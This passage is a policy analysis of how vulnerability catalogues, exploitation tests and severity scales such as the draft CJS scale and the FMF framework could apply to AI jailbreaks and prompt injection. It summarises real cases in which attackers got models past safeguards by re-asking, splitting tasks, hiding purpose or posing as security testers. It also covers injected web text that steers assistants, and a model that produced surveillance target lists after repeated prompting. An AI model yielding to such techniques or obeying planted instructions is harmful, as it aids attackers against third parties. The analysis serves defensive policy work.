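CVE entries usually refer to a second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which sorts flaws by type. Prompt injection has had its own type, CWE-1427, since late 2024. MITRE (2024) credits the submission to Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian, with portions taken from two proposals made in 2023. David C's account of how models read text gives reason to doubt that careful software could neutralise hostile text as it can with SQL injection, though the type's full title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", suggests that it could. CWE-1427 covers a whole class of flaws, so it can't be given a remediation deadline, but it makes the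 relevant CVE entries easier to find. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to pick out the AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025.

Several other catalogues can include jailbreaks, prompt injections or the harm they cause. MITRE ATLAS describes techniques for attacking AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems, and Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays people for finding them. The AI Incident Database records events in which AI caused harm, and held 1,130 of them at the end of 2024. The table draws partly on a comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

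| Catalogue | What it lists | Who can submit | Duty that an entry creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Single flaws in named products | Anyone can ask, but a numbering authority decides | US civilian agencies using the product must fix it on CISA's timetable |
| CWE | Types of weakness, such as CWE-1427 | Anyone can propose a type, but MITRE decides | None |
| CERT/CC notes | Flaws in any vendor's products, including jailbreaks | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | None |
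| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and incidents | Anyone willing to complete at least 15 fields | None |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in AI systems | Anyone who gives their identity | None |
| 0DIN | Flaws in AI systems, including jailbreaks | Researchers, for a reward | None |
| AI Incident Database | Harmful events, as well as hazards and vulnerabilities | Anyone, anonymously if they wish, subject to review | None |

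The CVE list is the only one whose entries oblige anyone to act, but it is also the least open to including jailbreaks. The closest alternative is CERT/CC, which publishes jailbreaks in the same numbered series as flaws in disk drivers and machine-learning software, and contacts the vendors before publishing. A government could attach deadlines to that series without waiting for the CVE Program to change its definition of a vulnerability. Someone would still have to decide which developers were affected and when each had finished fixing the problem.

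A public list of jailbreaks could also help attackers. A CVE record should contain enough detail to distinguish a flaw from similar ones. For ordinary software, naming the faulty component is often enough, and this doesn't tell an attacker how to exploit it. Jailbreaks usually differ by technique, so an entry precise enough to show whether two reports match would also give attackers a hint. A body that set deadlines for jailbreaks might have to keep the details confidential and publish only an identifying number, the affected models and the dates.

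### Getting reports to the right people

A catalogue also depends on people sending it their findings. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CISA and CERT/CC. They found five problems:

- Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting systems existed, or what would happen to a report afterwards. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
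- It is often unclear which flaws a system accepts. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and takes only three of them through its vulnerability programme.
- The systems ask for different things. MITRE ATLAS has 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has seven.
- Reports seldom travel. There is little sign that developers publish them or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model probably has the same flaw.
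- Few systems tell people what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children produced by a model.

The fourth problem matters most for a deadline. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to one developer and it also works on five other developers' models, those five may not learn of it until attackers are using it. A deadline that starts when a developer receives a report would start only for the first developer.

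Longpre and colleagues built an open-source reporting system, FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and takes the report no further. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It doesn't store reports, but the reporter can keep the file, or choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and send it to all of them at once.

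This would help the five developers who never heard about the jailbreak, but recipients would still have to work out whether the six reports, or six reworded prompts, amount to one flaw. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed it in response. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They describe it as a tool for coordination, not for complying with a regulator's demands.

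### What vendors rule out

Developers and deployers often turn away jailbreak reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies with substantial AI products handle reports of flaws. They found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. They classed 39% of the companies as restrictive, because these companies rejected AI reports or offered nowhere to send them, and another 44% as silent on AI reports.

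The companies that did address AI were much readier to accept some flaws than others:

| Type of flaw | How often in scope |
|---|---|
| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 17% |

These percentages are based on only 48 companies, the ones whose policies mentioned AI flaws. They also reflect written policies, and a company can fix a jailbreak that its policy excludes or accept the report through another channel. OpenAI, for instance, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy but asks people to report them elsewhere. The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaks is still large, and it matches the CVE working group's view that flaws in applications are easier to treat as vulnerabilities.

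Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies. Most incidents concerned harmful or false content, whereas the policies focused on technical flaws such as unauthorised access to data. Companies have therefore been most willing to accept reports about the flaws that appear least often in public incidents, perhaps partly because technical flaws have recognisable fixes. A deadline tied to what vendors already accept as vulnerabilities would cover many prompt injections but miss most jailbreaks.

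### Bills and federal policy

Congress has considered extending the existing vulnerability databases to AI. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have had NIST and CISA adapt the National Vulnerability Database and the CVE system to AI flaws. NIST's database adds details, such as severity scores, to CVE records. A House bill from the same year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would also have had NIST update its database. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither would have set a deadline for developers to fix the flaws.

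The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre through which companies and government would exchange warnings about threats to AI systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports the idea and urges that new standards for AI vulnerabilities become part of the CVE Program. Such a centre could quickly alert several developers to the same jailbreak, but its members would need an agreed way to name each jailbreak.

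The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for leading AI companies whose models can find flaws in other people's software faster than the existing process can handle them. Participants must check for duplicates and supply evidence that others can reproduce. These requirements would also be useful for jailbreaks, but the trial covers flaws that AI finds, not ways around a model's own safeguards.

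## What counts as active exploitation

Even if a jailbreak had an identifier, CISA would not add it to the KEV catalogue without evidence that attackers were using it. A researcher's test of ordinary software is usually easy to tell from an attack, but a researcher, a curious teenager and a criminal may all type the same jailbreak into the same chat window.

### From a published technique to harm

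| Step | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technique | Someone posts code that exploits the flaw | Someone posts a prompt or explains how to write one | Someone explains how to hide instructions in a page |
| Demonstration | A researcher runs the code on her own machine | A researcher gets a forbidden answer and reports it | A researcher hijacks her own assistant |
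| Attempt by a real attacker | An attacker runs the code on someone else's machine | A user with a harmful purpose tries the prompt | An attacker plants instructions where strangers' assistants will read them |
| Successful misuse | The attacker gets in | The model gives the answer | An assistant obeys |
| Harm | The attacker steals or destroys data | The user hurts someone with the answer | The victim loses money or data |

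CISA treats a software flaw as exploited from the third step onwards, even if the attempt fails. By CISA's definition, someone must have run malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, and must have meant the attack to succeed. CISA does not consider how easy the flaw would be to exploit. The choice of definition affects the count. The security company Expel reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 CVE entries it tracks for AI products, most of which are ordinary software flaws. Expel's figure includes published demonstrations, which CISA would not count.

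CISA's definition doesn't work well for jailbreaks. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a forum and thousands of people try it that evening. They run no malicious code, and they have the developer's permission to use the service, though not to jailbreak it. But they all want the jailbreak to work. If their attempts count, nearly every jailbreak becomes "actively exploited" within hours of being posted, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. If they don't count, someone has to separate the curious users from the dangerous ones, which is hard because curious users often ask dangerous questions to test the safeguards.

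A failed attempt is weaker evidence of active exploitation for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. An attack that fails against a patched server is still evidence that unpatched servers are at risk. But all users of the same version of a hosted model face much the same safeguards, so a blocked jailbreak suggests there is nothing to fix. The jailbreak might still work after repeated tries or on another developer's model, so the developer should probably test it further and warn other developers.

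A better trigger for jailbreaks would be the fourth step, when a user who appears to have a harmful purpose gets past the safeguards. Developers already judge users' purposes. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, partly on how clear the user's intent was and how the user tried to avoid detection. But for the worst harms, such as a biological weapon, even one success may be too many. The US government restricted Fable 5 after a demonstration, without waiting for such a success.

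Counting attempts as active exploitation makes more sense for prompt injection, because the person whose assistant reads the planted text never agreed to take part in a test.

### Attackers who got past safeguards

The fullest public accounts of jailbreaks in use come from developers' threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, attackers got past Claude's safeguards by fairly simple means:

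- **Asking again.** A user linked to China's security services asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".
- **Splitting up the work.** Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building spying software. The safeguards were less reliable when the attacker broke the project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions.
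- **Hiding the purpose.** Weapons engineers in northern Yemen concealed what their guidance software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

Attackers can also succeed by lying to the model. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group told Claude that it was a security firm testing its clients' defences. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group went after about 30 organisations and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

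These cases show that attackers have reached the fourth step and sometimes the fifth, but few of them involve a jailbreak that could be catalogued. When an attacker splits a project into harmless requests, no single request is the jailbreak. The lie about security testing worked because a real tester could legitimately have asked for much of the same help. A regulator could therefore be certain that attackers had exploited a model but have no specific jailbreak to set a deadline for.

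The closest match to a KEV entry is a case of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic hides Claude's detailed reasoning, partly to prevent this. One AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic therefore had evidence that specific techniques worked and that the lab was using them repeatedly, plainly not just out of curiosity.

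Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common jailbreaks are, and they cover only Claude. Guru and colleagues' sample is larger, but it includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse. The share of users they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% from the first half of the year to the second, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. Their scores also measure how much AI helped an attacker, not whether the attacker needed a jailbreak.

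In January 2025, Microsoft sued ten members of Storm-2139, a foreign-based group, as part of its action against sellers of illicit access to AI models. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports Microsoft's claim that the group used a "sophisticated scheme" to bypass the protections around its Azure OpenAI services. The suit suggests organised misuse rather than curiosity. But Microsoft's claim is an allegation, not a court finding, and people can bypass a service's protections with stolen logins as well as with jailbreaks.

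### Misuse that the model allowed

Much of the harm described in Anthropic's report did not require a jailbreak. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 real people. The company's instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play service's, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

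Some of the gaps were deliberate. Two researchers used Claude in work on venoms and toxins that could have led to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier mostly did not block them because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Other gaps were probably unintended. Claude refused when Iranian security units asked it outright to profile people, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance software.

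A deadline for jailbreaks should not cover these cases, because the users bypassed nothing. But leaving them out gives developers an incentive to forbid less. A developer that permits nearly everything will have hardly any jailbreaks, since users have few rules to get round, so it would face fewer deadlines than a stricter developer even if its model did more harm.

Attackers can also move from one model to another. One online platform let virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service use AI models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so customers could get an answer without a jailbreak.

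### Prompt injection on live web pages

There is more independent evidence about prompt injection because anyone can search the public web for planted instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. An injection can appear in more than one row of the table below.

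| What the planted text tries to do | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce rubbish or break down | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

Website operators had put 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from copying the content. Many of these injections are closer to a "no entry" sign than an attack, though some are hostile to whoever ignores them. If every planted instruction counted as exploitation, a website protecting its articles could start a remediation deadline for every developer whose model might read them.

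Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing these injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where text came from. These are laboratory results, so they don't show whether an assistant working for a real user ever followed the instructions on one of these pages. A search for known phrases will also miss injections with unusual wording.

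Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that most of what it found was pranks, attempts to influence search results, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Malicious injections became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. Its search left out most social media, and neither search could cover private email, where an attacker can target a specific victim.

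*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report, describes a clearer example of an attack. The report comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. A web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount contained hidden text telling any AI system that reviewed adverts to approve it. This would count as an attempt under CISA's test. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an advert checker in use, and no one can tell from the page alone which company's checker, if any, needs fixing.

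In one successful attack, according to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in a system that an AI company used for automated evaluations, and the system disclosed its credentials. The credentials included keys that gave access to several developers' models at the victim's expense. The attacker used the keys for further attacks and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The evidence covers every step from attempt to harm, and there is a particular product to repair. A search of the public web would not have found this attack, but Anthropic could investigate it because the attacker was also using Claude.

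### Who holds the evidence

For ordinary software, CISA does not depend on the vendor for evidence of attacks. It receives reports and also buys threat intelligence from private companies, according to SecurityWeek. An attack on a server leaves traces on the victim's machine, and the victim can show them to an investigator.

When someone jailbreaks a hosted model, the evidence is mainly in the developer's logs, or in a deployer's logs if the user came through another company's product. The user won't report the jailbreak, and any victims may never learn that AI was used. Anthropic says it can see influence operations being prepared but loses sight of them once they go live. Outsiders can see the resulting fake news sites but not the prompts behind them. Linking a particular jailbreak to a particular harm usually takes both kinds of evidence.

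Even the developer has incomplete information, because some business customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the provider does not store their requests. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic discovered the platform partly because its builders also used Claude through other accounts. After Anthropic imposed bans, the platform's customers continued to use Claude through partners that stored no data. A rule that abolished these arrangements would also make honest companies' secrets less secure.

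When someone exploits an open-weight model, often nobody else can see it. A consultant used Claude to design a system for Mali's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran local models on the service's own computers. Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not affect the system. If its operators jailbroke the local models, no developer would have a record of it.

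### A trigger that rewards not looking

If a deadline started when the developer detected exploitation, a developer could avoid deadlines by detecting less. Suppose attackers are using 50 jailbreaks against each of two developers. One has a large team of investigators and finds 30 of them, while the other finds three. The more careful developer gets ten times as many deadlines, which makes it look less safe.

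Software vendors have less reason to keep quiet about exploitation, because admitting it puts a deadline on their government customers rather than on the vendors themselves. CISA may also find out from someone else even if the vendor says nothing.

Developers also have other reasons to look for misuse, such as stopping competitors from copying their models. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company also admitted in its threat report that in one surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. But that admission didn't start a remediation deadline. If such admissions did, a company's lawyers might advise against publishing them.

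Reports from outsiders would help developers find exploitation. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Neither tip included a jailbreak, which outsiders can seldom provide, but Anthropic learned from both where to look. A rule could require a developer that receives a credible report to search its logs within a few days and tell the regulator what it found, so that the developer would not choose the date when the deadline for a fix starts.

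Governments may also learn of jailbreaks from seized computers, informants or criminal forums. An agency with such evidence could confirm exploitation without the developer's help. It might be unwilling to reveal its source, but the developer would need at least enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak. For prompt injection, an agency or security company could run decoy assistants with fake passwords, much as it runs honeypots now, and record which planted instructions were written to steal them.

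A regulator could also reward developers for looking for jailbreaks by giving them more time to fix those they find and report themselves than those an outsider finds first. It could require developers to keep certain logs for a minimum period and let an auditor check how well they search those logs, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

The regulator could also start a deadline without evidence of exploitation, as CISA's 2026 table already does for some flaws. For a jailbreak, the deadline could start when the technique is public and an independent tester finds that it still works on a seriously harmful request. The tester would not need the developer's logs, and could run the same test on an open-weight model. But this rule would start many more deadlines, including some for jailbreaks that no attacker ever uses.

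## How severe a jailbreak is

Under CISA's 2026 table, an agency can have three days to fix one flaw and until the next system upgrade to fix another. The deadlines differ because security teams can't fix everything at once and hurried fixes cause new problems. Both reasons also apply to jailbreaks. The extra false positives from a hurried fix are worth accepting if the jailbreak helps people write ransomware, but not if it only makes the model swear. Deadlines for jailbreaks would therefore need a severity rating that developers, researchers and regulators could all use.

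### Three ways to rank software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. NIST gave the maximum score to Log4Shell, a flaw found in December 2021 in Log4j, a logging tool used by Java applications worldwide (Beraud, 2024). The base score describes the flaw itself, so it is the same no matter who runs the affected software. Assessors can then adjust it for their own systems and for evidence of attacks. *Quick Reference Cheatsheet*, an unofficial guide, estimates that a score drops by 2.5 to 3.5 points if there is no known exploit, and by 1 to 1.5 if there is only a public demonstration.

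The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it draws on more than 1,400 features of each flaw and on data from companies that watch for attacks. It doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. The assessor answers a few questions, and the answers lead through a decision tree to an action such as "fix within three days". CISA's 2026 table is an SSVC tree written out in rows.

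### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, shortly after the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments can discuss a jailbreak's risks in the same terms. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Jailbreaks at each level are several times more serious than those at the level below.

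An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same job | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
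| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help an expert hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker needs to be an expert in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to use but gets the model to write attacks that professionals couldn't write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

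The assessor adds up the four scores, and a table converts the total into a level:

*total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability*

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level computed from the sum if they think it understates the risk, but they can't lower it.

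Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may produce an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks to make the overall risk much worse. Or the developer may have no way to mitigate it soon. This last reason is sensible if the level is a warning, because people should worry more about a problem that will persist. But if higher levels came with shorter deadlines, the jailbreaks that take longest to fix would get the least time. CISA avoids this problem with software by listing a flaw only when agencies have a clear action to take. Whoever sets deadlines for jailbreaks would have to ignore the last reason or accept a mitigation in place of a full fix.

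Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A public jailbreak that takes no effort to use but offers a modest gain could get the same total as a secret one that takes great skill but offers a large gain. The two probably shouldn't have the same deadline, since many people are likely to be using the public one already.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The breadth axis follows the distinction developers already make between universal and narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one unblocks a single request or a few similar ones. Some jailbreaks are even less serious because they only unblock probably innocent requests that are blocked as a safety margin.

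What lies beyond the margin also matters. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, are routine for professional security testers but dangerous in the wrong hands. Fable 5's classifiers block them for everyone until Anthropic has a better way to limit access to people it can trust.
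- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should go through, and any block is probably a false positive.

A universal jailbreak that opened the first two categories would be far more useful to an attacker than a narrow one. A serious cyberattack takes several steps, from finding a way in to stealing the data and hiding the traces. With a narrow jailbreak the attacker might get help with one step and need a new jailbreak for the next.

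Many narrow jailbreaks can still add up to a serious problem for a developer. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI reported running the same attacks on four leading models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and could break each of the two for under $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A scale that rates one jailbreak at a time could put each of those hundreds at a middling level, although together they would leave little to stop an attacker. The draft scale lets assessors raise the level for combinations at their discretion.

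### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic illustrates its scale with the Log4Shell vulnerability. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found this flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems that nobody else knew about. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

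A software flaw's CVSS base score doesn't change in this way. Log4Shell still has a score of 10 because a server running the vulnerable code is in as much danger as ever. CVSS measures the danger to the owner of the flawed software, while the CJS scale measures how much the jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

That makes sense as a measure of risk, but it means the score can change with the date of the assessment. If a competitor released a model that did the same work without a jailbreak, a CJS-3 jailbreak could drop to CJS-0. The floor rule does not prevent this, because it only stops assessors from going below the sum they have just calculated. A developer facing a deadline might then ask for a new assessment instead of fixing the jailbreak. A regulator could prevent that by using the score from the day the fix window opened.

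Existing tools include open-weight models, which already help with much of what hosted models refuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models with 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer to 44%, while every leading closed model stayed below 16% and the two lowest stayed below 1%. A jailbreak of a hosted model adds little if an attacker can already get the same answer from an open-weight model.

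It is harder to say whether another company's *jailbroken* model should count. If a technique works on eight developers' models, each developer could argue that attackers can get the same help from the other seven. All eight would then score zero, and none of the developers would have to fix the problem. To avoid this, assessors should exclude from the comparison any model that gives the answer only because of the same jailbreak.

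*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's 0DIN programme, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. This suits a warning to the whole industry, but a deadline for one developer should depend mainly on what the jailbreak does to that developer's model.

### A narrow jailbreak, step by step

In an invented example, a researcher finds a way of phrasing a request that makes a model write a working attack on one flaw in a brand of office printer. No public tool can attack this flaw, and the researcher tells only the developer.

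1. **Capability gain.** The score is above zero because no existing tool does the job, so the scoring continues. But only one in five of the programs the model writes actually works, and it takes an expert to tell which. The draft scale lowers the score in such cases, since the attacker still has to supply judgement that the model was supposed to replace. Say the assessor gives it 2 out of a possible 4.
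2. **Breadth.** The technique works on a single vulnerability, so it scores 0.
3. **Ease of weaponization.** One prompt is enough and the user needs no special skill with AI models, so the score is near the top of the axis.
4. **Discoverability.** A trusted reporter is keeping the technique secret, so it scores 0.

Breadth and discoverability both score zero, so the total is 2 plus the score for ease. If the researcher's notes leak onto a forum a week later, discoverability goes from zero to its maximum and the total rises, even though the model and the technique haven't changed. If somebody then finds that the same phrasing works on other kinds of flaw, breadth rises too. A deadline based on the level would therefore need a rule for shortening it partway through, like the rule in CISA's table for when the facts about a software flaw change.

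The assessor also has to decide whether to go above the floor. An unknown flaw in one brand of printer probably doesn't justify it, but an unknown flaw in something as common as Log4j would.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

By November 2026, the work had moved from one company to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announces Version 1.0 of a scale with four categories very similar to the company's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style rating system.

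The clearest changes are to the names, with "breadth" now called "scope" and "weaponization" now called "deployment". The announcement also defines jailbreaks as reproducible techniques, which would exclude a forbidden answer that somebody got once and could not get again. Executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorse the framework in the announcement, so several competing developers now at least agree on which properties of a jailbreak matter.

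The Frontier Model Forum presents the framework as a way to compare jailbreaks and decide which to deal with first, so that developers don't spend time on minor ones while serious ones wait. It does not announce response times for the ratings, so a company could give a jailbreak the highest rating, put it first in the queue and still take three months to fix it.

The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. A regulator would want the results before attaching legal deadlines to the levels, because if two competent assessors often differ by a level, a developer's deadline would depend on who did the scoring. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

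### Comparison with the federal rule

Neither scale has an axis for whether a jailbreak is already being exploited, although a vulnerability must meet that condition to enter the KEV catalogue. The closest axis is discoverability, but a jailbreak can be public before anyone has used it to do harm, and a criminal group can use one every day while keeping it secret. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended, so an assessor could count exploitation as a reason but isn't required to.

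| Variable in CISA's table | Nearest axis for jailbreaks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | None | The jailbreak scales rate a technique wherever the model is in use |
| KEV listing | Discoverability, loosely | Discoverability is about whether attackers could get the technique, and KEV listing is about whether they have used it |
| Automatability | Ease of weaponization, or of deployment | CISA asks a yes-or-no question about automating every step, while the jailbreak scales grade human effort |
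| Technical impact | Capability gain and breadth, or scope | CISA considers control over the flawed system, while the jailbreak scales consider help with attacking other systems |

A regulator could assess severity and exploitation separately, as CISA does, and set the deadline according to both. Evidence of exploitation could also correct a mistaken severity score. If skilled attackers keep making the effort to use a jailbreak that assessors rated CJS-0, it probably gives them something their other tools don't.

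But some exploited jailbreaks would score zero no matter how good the evidence was. The techniques an AI lab used to extract Claude's hidden reasoning would probably be CJS-0, because that reasoning doesn't necessarily help anyone break into a computer.

Prompt injection doesn't fit either scale well. When a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward someone's email, the attacker may learn nothing new about hacking. The harm depends on what the assistant can reach. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that the same jailbreak technique poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems by itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that covers a wider range of AI flaws and focuses first on agents. It is now at version 0.8. If a prompt injection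 flaw in a product has a CVE identifier, assessors can also give it an ordinary CVSS score.

Both scales also leave out biological and chemical weapons. The four axes could be adapted, but the scoring would have to change. Turning a model's answer into a weapon takes laboratory work, so the score for ease of weaponization could no longer depend mostly on skill with prompts. If a jailbreak gave someone real help in causing a pandemic, few people would want a longer deadline just because the jailbreak was hard to find.

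### Who decides the score

The developer usually decides how severe a jailbreak is. Researchers can send suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has tested models for many developers before release. In August 2026, he and a colleague complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers grade findings by rubrics that outsiders can't see. They wrote that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. The article also points out that Anthropic's new reporting channel is only for cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate bug bounties that pay people for finding flaws related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

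With a published scale, the two sides in a dispute over severity could at least find the axis on which they disagree. But neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's announcement describes a way to appeal a rating. A researcher who thinks a software vendor has understated a flaw can point to the score in NIST's database, whereas jailbreaks have no such independent score.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 could receive very different scores. The US government thought it serious enough to restrict the model. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same attacks. If those tests are right, the capability gain was close to zero and the jailbreak belonged at or near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic may be right, but it has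 a stake in the rating because it lost its two best models for weeks over the finding, and it then drafted a scale that would rate the jailbreak as minor.

The rule about the floor limits a developer's discretion only after it has scored the four axes. The score for capability gain matters most, because a zero ends the process before that rule applies. Outsiders will often find this score hard to check, because judging the quality of the model's work takes hacking expertise. Oathout and colleagues recommend defining a violation before testing starts, then scoring the request and the model's answer separately and having cybersecurity experts examine whatever the model built. An independent laboratory could also follow these steps. If a developer and a finder still disagreed, a regulator could apply the higher score until the laboratory reported, so that the developer wouldn't gain time by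 arguing.

### Lessons from CVSS

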